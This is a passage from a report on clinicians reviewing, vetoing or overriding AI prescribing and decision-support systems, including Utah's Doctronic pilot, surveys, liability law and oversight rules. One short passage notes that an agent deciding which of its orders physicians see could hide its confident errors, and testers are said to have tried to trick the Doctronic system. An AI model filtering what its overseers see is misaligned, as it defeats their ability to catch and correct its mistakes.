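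Reviewers should also read a random sample of the releases. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to have a policy on which emergency removals they review and how often, but doesn't require them to review every one. When a practitioner personally orders, prepares and gives a drug, the Joint Commission's *Medication* doesn't require a pharmacist to review it later, but advises hospitals to consider checking a random sample. If a reviewer reads 50 releases and finds 10 were not urgent, the true share of non-urgent releases is probably between 11% and 33%. That range is precise enough to show that the hospital has a problem, but the sample is far too small to compare individual doctors, who might have only two or three cases each.

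The reviewer should judge each case on what the clinician knew at the time. A patient who recovered quickly may still have been in danger when the clinician decided, and an order may have been safe to delay even if the patient later died. Hiding the outcome until the reviewer has made a judgment helps.

The pattern of emergency releases can point to their cause. If one doctor declares far more emergencies than colleagues with similar patients, the head of department should talk to that doctor. If everyone declares more emergencies after 8:00 pm, the more likely cause is too few pharmacy staff at night. Yale New Haven Health tells staff to call the covering pharmacist when an order is stuck but the patient can wait, though staff will follow that advice only if someone answers.

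If a hospital audits only the orders that staff released, its clinicians will learn to hold orders, because nobody asks them about patients who waited. The hospital should therefore also audit a sample of held orders, looking for patients who got worse before the reviewer answered or who never received a drug they needed. The Philadelphia researchers found their four patients by searching for them, and a count of overrides would have missed all four.

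## When the AI system issues the order and the clinician can veto it

In the disputes described so far, the patient usually receives nothing new until a person signs an order. But when an AI agent issues the order, it goes ahead unless someone stops it, so a clinician who is busy, asleep or unaware of the order has in effect agreed to it.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 orders, of which 30 are wrong. A physician has time to open 600 of them and catches 80% of the errors in those. If errors are equally common in the orders the physician does not open, the results are:

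| | Physician must sign each order | Physician can only veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders that reach patients | 4 | 16 |
| Orders left waiting | 400 | 0 |

A physician's inattention delays treatment if orders need a signature, but lets wrong orders through if the physician has only a veto. Neither arrangement is always safer. By the rule in the previous section, a veto makes more sense when waiting is harmful and a wrong order does little damage before someone can correct it.

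An AI agent may also decide which of its orders a physician sees. If it refers only the cases it is unsure about, no physician will see the mistakes it makes with confidence, whereas a doctor who dismisses a warning at least knows about the patient.

### How Utah's pilot renews prescriptions

Utah began the best-known American test in January 2026. The state's AI policy office can suspend some state rules for a company that wants to try a new product, and it did so for Doctronic, whose AI system answers health questions and offers video visits with doctors. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal works as follows:

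1. The patient creates an account, acknowledges a notice that they are dealing with AI, and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name, drug and dose.
3. The software looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, a network for electronic prescriptions. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, a Utah physician takes over.
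4. The AI system asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends one for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician.

The system must also refer a case when it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication, or when the case is more complex than its preset limits allow. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it to a Doctronic physician if they have doubts.

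The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinner apixaban. The AI system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and Doctronic left out all injections. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring. But the agreement's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and furosemide, which removes excess fluid. Doctors usually order periodic blood tests for patients on either drug. The AI system asks patients about these tests, but they may not remember the results. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

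The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals, monthly |

The AI system issues orders by default only in the second and third phases. In those phases, a physician's veto comes late, because a patient with a 30-day renewal may have taken every tablet before a monthly review. The pharmacist is the last professional who can stop the drug before the patient gets it, but would have less information about the patient than the AI system has collected.

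Doctronic must report each month how many requests the system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns about. It must also supply a random sample of cases. Either side can end the agreement at any time. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to a year, so the pilot needed that extension to continue beyond October 2026.

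### Results and changes during 2026

About three months after the launch, every renewal still needed a clinician's authorisation, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

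The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described results from the first five. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give roughly these numbers:

| AI system's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
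|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Refer | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Refer | Physician thought the referral overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The second figure is biased upward because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Someone should also have rechecked a sample of the renewals that the first physician approved. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

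In the later phases, all 65 renewals that the first physician questioned would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them. Most would probably do no harm, since the physician usually objected that information was missing. But even if 250 patients go through the first phase without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. The system would then approve renewals for some of the 87 patients it referred unnecessarily, but it could also approve them for some of the 193 it was right to refer. After such a change, physicians should go back to reviewing renewals before they go out, because the earlier results would describe a different system. Fierce Healthcare also describes a looser second phase than the agreement does, with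 checks on only 10% of cases. If the phase runs that way, physicians will never review most of the first renewals that the system issues alone.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It objected that officials had not consulted it, and that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board. The state kept the pilot going and set up a working group with the board.

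The board's clinical objection is sound, although it applies to any doctor who renews a prescription without speaking to the patient. Even when a physician finds a renewal acceptable, the drug may no longer be the best choice. The agreement limits how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician, but the value of that safeguard depends on how low the limit is.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has since approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. It treats only adults without severe acne and can't prescribe oral drugs. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions every day. Later, a sample is checked weekly. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more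 than 96% of the system's recommendations. A late veto is less worrying here than in Doctronic's pilot, because a day or two of the wrong acne cream seldom does lasting harm.

### A trial in transplant patients

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) write that they know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, by Chen and colleagues (2025). The trial used an algorithm called daGOAT for patients who had received a transplant from a half-matched donor. These patients can develop graft-versus-host disease, a potentially fatal complication in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. daGOAT analysed laboratory data and prescribed a drug that suppresses the immune system, unless a physician vetoed the prescription.

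This setting suits a veto because the algorithm makes one narrow decision about one complication, and a specialist team is already watching the patient closely. The decision is still dangerous, since too little immune suppression leaves the patient vulnerable to the disease and too much raises the risk of infection.

In any trial where physicians can veto the algorithm's prescriptions, patients' outcomes depend on both the algorithm and the physicians, so good outcomes would not show that the algorithm is safe on its own. A small number of vetoes could mean either that the algorithm is nearly always right or that the physicians have stopped checking. Independent experts could find out which by judging a sample of the prescriptions without knowing which ones the physicians had vetoed.

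### The federal bill

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system qualify under federal law as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it in January 2025. The bill requires permission from both a state and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although LaRocco and colleagues describe either one as sufficient. It does not require that a clinician review the prescriptions or be able to veto them, so those safeguards would depend on the state and the FDA.

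The bill had not become law by July 2026, and it will lapse if it does not do so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah had waived its own requirements, and the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A state can't waive federal law, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology, so it is unsettled whether such systems need the FDA's permission first.

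### A survey of 136 prescribers

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs what they would want from an autonomous system. Three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were nurse practitioners. Most came from one university-associated hospital system, so the results may not represent prescribers elsewhere. 86% of the respondents already used AI at work.

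Few respondents supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Renewing low-risk drugs had the most support, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. No more than 5% supported either new prescriptions or renewals of high-risk drugs.

The researchers then described an agent that stops and refers a case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. When asked how much this mechanism affected their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism. The question had no answer for people who would refuse either way, and many of them probably chose this one, so the result doesn't show that 67.4% would permit AI prescribing with the mechanism.

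Respondents also rated how safe two agents were compared with one that never refers a case, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe. The calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so respondents thought referrals based on unreliable confidence were less safe than no referrals. One possible reason is that a clinician who receives a few referred cases may assume the rest are safe.

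No single option for who should set the threshold had majority support. Regulators, independent clinical boards and groups that include patients together drew 59.5%, but those bodies could choose very different thresholds. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to set it.

The next questions described two cases that an agent had referred because of low confidence. In one, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not favour any of them, which is aleatoric uncertainty. In the other, the training data contained few patients like this one, which is epistemic uncertainty. About 60% of respondents thought the two cases needed fundamentally different approaches, and 22.7% would have handled them the same way. Their preferences for the screen were:

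| What the screen should show | Several defensible drugs | Unusual patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs, with the AI system's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues recommend hiding the AI system's recommendation when the patient is unlike those it learned from, because clinicians might follow a suggestion that has no sound basis. The survey only partly supports this, since fewer than half of respondents wanted the suggestion hidden. A compromise would be to show the clinical data first and reveal the recommendation once the clinician has recorded a choice, as in the blinded review described earlier.

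The last questions concerned a patient who has a serious reaction to a drug that an agent prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5 in four scenarios:

| AI system's confidence | Agent did not refer the case | Agent referred the case and the clinician agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Organisations more responsible than individuals | Organisations more responsible, but less clearly |
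| High | Organisations more responsible; AI company rated 0.29 points higher than at low confidence | Organisations more responsible; clinician rated 0.16 points lower than at low confidence |

Comparing organisations with individuals can be misleading, because the individuals' average combines the clinician's rating with the patient's, which was always the lowest. Suppose respondents gave the clinician 4, the patient 0 and each organisation 3. The organisations would average 3 and the individuals 2, even though the clinician had the highest rating.

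LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when an agent tells them it is unsure and they can make a real decision. That is plausible, but the difference of 0.16 points is small, and respondents may have thought it more excusable to agree with a confident agent. The agent in the scenarios also either referred the case and stated its confidence or did neither, so the survey can't show how much clinicians value seeing the confidence itself.

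In the optional comments, respondents worried most that clinicians would take the blame for the AI system's mistakes. One respondent pointed out that clinicians learn from renewal requests how long it has been since a patient's last visit. If an agent handles the requests, the clinic loses that reminder unless the agent sends a notice of each renewal.

### How much autonomy the safeguards leave

LaRocco and colleagues argue that safe autonomous prescribing needs calibrated thresholds, separate treatment of the two kinds of uncertainty, and a record of the reasoning behind each decision. They believe an agent with all three would resemble a closely supervised advisory tool, with little autonomy in the usual sense.

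This depends on how many cases the agent refers, which varies greatly with the referral threshold. Doctronic's system referred 28% of requests, and under the agreement's second phase it would issue the other 72% without prior approval. An agent with a narrow task could meet all three requirements and still act alone most of the time. The argument is stronger for difficult or dangerous orders, where the threshold would have to be so strict that a person saw nearly every order.

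LaRocco and colleagues also consider the objection that their requirements are too demanding. Doctors use some drugs because trials show that they work, even when nobody fully understands how, and regulators could likewise judge an agent by its results and restrict it to a narrow range of tasks. They reply that an agent acting alone still needs some signal, for each decision, of when to stop. Both safeguards are useful, but a confidence threshold doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence. Restricting the system to a short list of low-risk drugs limits the damage from those mistakes too.

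The argument for fewer checks is that they would improve access to treatment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment for three weeks may miss doses and have a stroke. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Suppose that 72 of the 720 patients whose renewals the AI system recommended would otherwise have gone without their drug for some weeks. Even if all 22 renewals that neither physician approved were mistakes, the system would do more good than harm unless a mistaken renewal was, on average, more than about three times as bad as a gap in treatment. A fairer comparison would favor the AI system more, because doctors also make mistaken renewals.

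However, this is an argument for using the AI system, not for removing the physician. In the pilot's first phase, patients could apply at any hour, the AI system collected the history, and a physician gave the final approval. If that approval takes a few hours and the patient has tablets left, removing it barely helps the patient. It mainly saves physicians' time, which matters more as the service grows. At two minutes per approval, a million renewals would occupy about 19 full-time physicians for a year.

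A renewal service could keep the physician's signature without letting patients run out of medication. If no physician had opened a request by the day before the last tablet, the agent could issue a week's supply instead of 90 days', provided the drug was low-risk and nothing had triggered a referral. The request would stay open until a physician answered it and would count as unreviewed in the monthly report.

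## Who is responsible, what must be recorded and who may refuse

When a disputed order harms a patient, a court may have to decide whether the clinician was at fault. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out how English law would apply. The patient has to show that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard, not just that the clinician was wrong, and that the poor care probably caused the harm.

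English courts use two tests to judge a doctor's care. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. The Bolitho test, from 1997, adds that this opinion must be logically defensible, so doctors can't defend a bad practice just by showing that many colleagues share it.

### Overriding a correct warning

Suppose the AI system advises against the antibiotic ordered for the warfarin patient's simple urinary infection, the doctor overrides it, and the patient has a serious bleed. A court would ask what a responsible doctor could have decided with the information available at the time. Even though the warning was right, the doctor might have a good defence if they knew that the patient was allergic to the usual alternatives and arranged clotting tests. The defence would be weak if they had dismissed the warning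 unread and arranged no tests.

The patient must also show that following the warning would probably have prevented the bleed. If 1% of similar patients bleed without the antibiotic and 3% bleed with it, the combination causes about two in three bleeds among patients on both drugs, so it probably caused this one. If the antibiotic raised the risk to only 1.5%, the combination would cause one bleed in three, and on those figures alone the claim would fail. An English court has considered using a doubling of the risk as a test of causation, but Berz notes that judges are reluctant to decide individual cases from population statistics.

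### Following a wrong recommendation

Suppose the doctor in the earlier paracetamol example accepts the larger dose, which the AI system calculated from a wrongly recorded weight, and the child suffers liver damage. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI system's advice. A doctor who had examined the child could see that the recorded weight was wrong, so that advice would be a poor defence. The hospital would probably be liable too, because employers in England are normally legally responsible for their staff's negligence.

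Berz describes a harder case, in which an AI tool misses a brain tumour and the doctor orders no further tests. If a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, had recommended the tool, relying on it would at first sight be reasonable. That defence is weaker if the doctor used the tool outside its intended purpose, if nobody had validated it for patients like this one, or if other evidence pointed to a tumour. Berz thinks the doctor may have a duty to investigate further when a mistake could be fatal and there is no way to tell why the tool produced its output.

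### When a clinician must engage with AI advice

Berz concludes that English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, even from systems that outperform the average doctor. One reason is that such a system may not outperform the individual doctor treating a particular patient. Another is that it can improve average results while doing worse for a minority, such as people with rare conditions.

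In Berz's view, a duty to engage with a recommendation arises only under three conditions:

1. The tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, which includes having regulatory approval and staying within its intended use.
2. A body such as NICE has endorsed it, or competent doctors have come to use it as a matter of course.
3. The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it produced this recommendation.

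If all three conditions are met, a doctor may still depart from the advice but has to give a clinical reason. General unease about AI would not be enough. Dr Parker could point out that few patients in PE-TER's training data had both kidney disease and a previous bleed, which is the kind of reason Berz has in mind.

The third condition is the most debatable, since doctors also use drugs that nobody fully understands. Berz notes that drugs have met clear standards of safety and effectiveness, while the standards for AI are less developed. That is a stronger argument for better testing than for explanations. If a large trial showed that patients did better when doctors followed an AI tool, it would be hard to defend ignoring the tool because its reasoning was obscure.

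Berz's analysis covers systems that find patterns in medical data and leaves out language models. A language model can easily give a clinical explanation, but that explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a fluent explanation alone shouldn't meet the third condition.

### When missing records count against the defendant

A patient who sues often can't tell what the software showed or why the doctor rejected it. Under English law, a court may sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have kept it.

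Berz contrasts two cases about missing records. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a call log was missing, but the defendant had no duty to keep it, and the court refused to hold its absence against the defendant. To rely on a missing AI record, a patient would therefore have to show that the hospital had a duty to keep it and that the duty was meant to protect against this kind of gap in the evidence. The patient would still have to prove the case overall.

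Berz explains that Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act will require organisations in member states that use high-risk AI to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short for a hospital, because patients in England normally have three years to bring a claim, and children have longer. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would often have no logs to use in defending its decisions. Hospitals should keep the logs as long as the rest of the patient's record.

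### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Lay juries usually decide American malpractice cases that go to trial. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain. When AI wasn't mentioned, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the system had found it.

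Agreeing with a wrong AI system thus protected the radiologist only a little, while disagreeing with a correct one hurt the radiologist's case considerably. When both had missed the bleed, telling some participants how often the system wrongly called a scan normal cut support for the patient from a half to a third. Hospitals should therefore keep records of the error rates for each type of warning. Without them, a jury might assume that a doctor who overrode the order checker in the earlier example had ignored a reliable alarm, even though 85% of its flags were false.

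The verdict also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 participants. The radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI system had flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after.

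With about 140 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The result gives hospitals a legal reason to save the doctor's first judgement. It doesn't show that reading a scan twice finds more bleeds, because the radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times.

Two other experiments concerned a medical order. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an AI system recommended a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose was either the standard 900 milligrams or an unusual 4,500, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane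 and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with American adults and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI advice | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
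| Standard | High | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The published figure of 60.07 for one group of German physicians is a misprint, and the other results imply about 6.07.

Doctors who rejected standard advice received the lowest ratings, but they also gave five times the usual dose. It is therefore fairer to measure the AI system's influence by comparing doctors who gave the same dose with and without its support. In 2020, that support raised the American ratings by 1.22 points for either dose. By 2023, the difference was 0.42 points. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose had no clear advantage in any of the groups.

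These experiments probably overstate the effect AI would have in a real trial. Participants read a short summary, heard no opposing experts and didn't debate the case with other jurors. Almost all the average ratings in the dose experiments were above the midpoint of 4, so participants found most of these decisions fairly reasonable despite the harm.

The results could still influence how doctors behave. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then undergo unnecessary tests. A doctor who correctly rejects bad advice rarely ends up in court, so lawsuits draw attention mainly to the overrides that went wrong.

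### European and American rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to Berz, an AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale.

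These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. Federal law exempts some of this software from medical device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The FDA kept this condition in its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support, and it expects developers to describe the software's inputs, logic and testing in plain language.

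The American condition concerns what the software makes available, so a product can meet it even if no doctor has time to read the explanation. The European rules come closer to addressing that problem because they require support for the person overseeing the system. Neither set of rules specifies whom a doctor should call about a disputed order, or how soon.

### The sepsis alert at UC Davis

Nurses may have less freedom to reject an alert than doctors do. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert indicated that a patient had sepsis, but Beebe was sure it was wrong because it had not taken his leukaemia into account. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol, that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and that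 she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which added to his costs and exposed him to a risk of infection, and the test found no sepsis.

The hospital, however, said that the protocol was recommended but not required, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violate standards of care. It added that a nurse who strongly disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the physician.

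Beebe would have had to call a physician on either account, but the accounts differ on what she could do if nobody answered and what would happen to her if she was wrong. A written rule should cover both points, because a nurse who fears punishment will follow the alert regardless of the hospital's official position.

The negative test doesn't prove the alert was unreasonable. Leukaemia can cause abnormal blood counts that resemble signs of infection, but it also makes infections more likely and more dangerous. A blood test does much less harm than missing sepsis, so a nurse who wants to skip it should reach a physician within minutes. A nurse has a stronger case for refusing when the protocol could cause serious harm, as with the fluids that Adam Hart refused to give a dialysis patient.

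National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% could override the system, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union campaigns for limits on AI, and the last three figures come from only about 250 nurses.

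Some evidence suggests that a nurse's unease deserves attention. Becker's Hospital Review describes Concern, a model built by Columbia University researchers that uses how often nurses check a patient and notes such as "seems off". It detected deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods did. This supports nurses who are worried about a patient more than nurses who, like Beebe, believe an alarm is false.

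### Laws and contracts that protect an override

California came closest to giving clinicians a legal right to override AI. Assembly Bill 2575 would have required hospitals to tell staff that they could override decision-support software when their judgement or the standard of care required it. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill would also have banned employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding the software or relying on it. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

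Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports his objection that the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards outside that office's expertise. The objection has some force, since an official without medical advice can't tell whether an override was reasonable. The state could have addressed it by having a clinical board advise the commissioner.

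Newsom signed a weaker bill, Assembly Bill 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic, it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care, and bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed staff. Beebe could cite this law in a similar dispute, but it lacks the vetoed bill's specific protection against retaliation. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had backed, and that the two he vetoed would have protected health workers.

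Other proposals have made less progress:

- **Congress:** Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in October 2025 to protect health professionals who override AI. LegiScan lists no action since its referral to a committee the same day. The bill faces the same January deadline as the Healthy Technology Act.
- **Illinois:** A bill described in the Illinois General Assembly's *REGISTERED NURSE USE OF AI* (2026) would keep decision-support software under a registered nurse's control and ban the use of AI as a substitute for nursing. The House sent it to its Rules Committee in February 2026.
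- **Washington:** A law signed by March 2026 reserves nursing titles and services for licensed people, as Nodell (2026), in *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse*, explains. That stops a chatbot from calling itself a nurse, but does not settle what a nurse may do about an alert.

Unions can also bargain for protection. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI safeguards in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). In a case like Beebe's, a useful clause would let a nurse pause a disputed step while calling a physician, and would bar discipline for an honest objection if the nurse recorded the reason.

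### What to record

The record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. The table uses the patient who takes warfarin and has Pneumocystis pneumonia:

| Item | Example | Who enters it |
|---|---|---|
| First order, before any AI advice | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, full treatment dose; doctor highly confident | Software |
| AI output as the doctor saw it, with model version, confidence and data used | "Choose another antibiotic", 96%; warfarin listed, no diagnosis | Software |
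| Facts the AI system lacked | Laboratory confirmed Pneumocystis this morning | Doctor |
| Reason for the decision | Delay could be fatal; will lower warfarin and test clotting daily | Doctor |
| Reviewer's opinion before and after seeing both proposals | Start now; unchanged | Senior clinician |
| Patient's view | Understands the risk of bleeding and agrees | Doctor |
| Times | Signed 2:05 pm, reviewer called 2:08, answered 2:15, first dose 2:40 | Software |
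| Final order and responsible person | Original order with daily clotting tests; ward doctor | Software |
| Outcome | No bleed by day 14 | Added later as a separate entry |

The outcome needs a separate entry so that nobody rewrites the reasons after learning how the case ended. The software should save the same record when a doctor accepts the AI system's advice.

In Kusterbeck's *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (2023), the informatics professor Dean Sittig says the record should show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and made a decision. A mistake then looks more like an error of judgement than carelessness. David Bates of Harvard Medical School advises doctors to write down why the recommendation doesn't suit that patient. "Patient had a hysterectomy" explains why a doctor ignored a prompt for a pregnancy test, which "clinical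 judgement" does not.

Writing takes time, so the software should fill in most of the record. If doctors spent half a minute on each of the order checker's 585 flags, they would need almost five hours per 10,000 orders. They would need about two hours if they had to give a reason only for the 250 disputes that went to a pharmacist in the earlier example.

### Blame without time to check

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a summary of an article in The BMJ, argues that requiring clinicians to approve AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a doctor sees a harmless thyroid cyst on an ultrasound scan, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the advice could lead to needless treatment, while rejecting it means extra paperwork and possible liability if the tool was right. The policy assumes that busy clinicians can care for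 patients and also catch the errors of a complex system.

That assumption is often false. Suppose a doctor receives 40 AI recommendations a day, each takes two minutes to check, and the doctor has 20 minutes to spare. The doctor can check ten. If the hospital requires a signature on all 40, the doctor will sign 30 without checking them. The prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey feared being blamed for mistakes of this kind.

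The vetoed California bill was meant to limit this transfer of blame. According to its digest on CalMatters, it would have stopped companies that developed or modified the software from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the defendant's own liability. Nonalgorithmic notes that the governor did not discuss this provision in his veto message, so it's unclear whether he opposed it.

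The objection is a good argument against making the clinician the only safeguard, but a weaker one against giving the clinician the final say. A doctor without the final say might have to carry out an order they believe is dangerous and could still be sued afterwards. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu propose dividing responsibility according to control. Physicians would answer for their judgement in the individual case, hospitals for testing and monitoring the system locally, and developers for its design and known limitations.

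This division is fair only if a hospital that relies on a doctor's check shows that the doctor had time to make it. The times in the record can help show this. If doctors typically dismiss a warning within four seconds, the problem may lie in the hospital's workload and alert settings as well as with the doctors, and the hospital should send them fewer warnings or give them more time.
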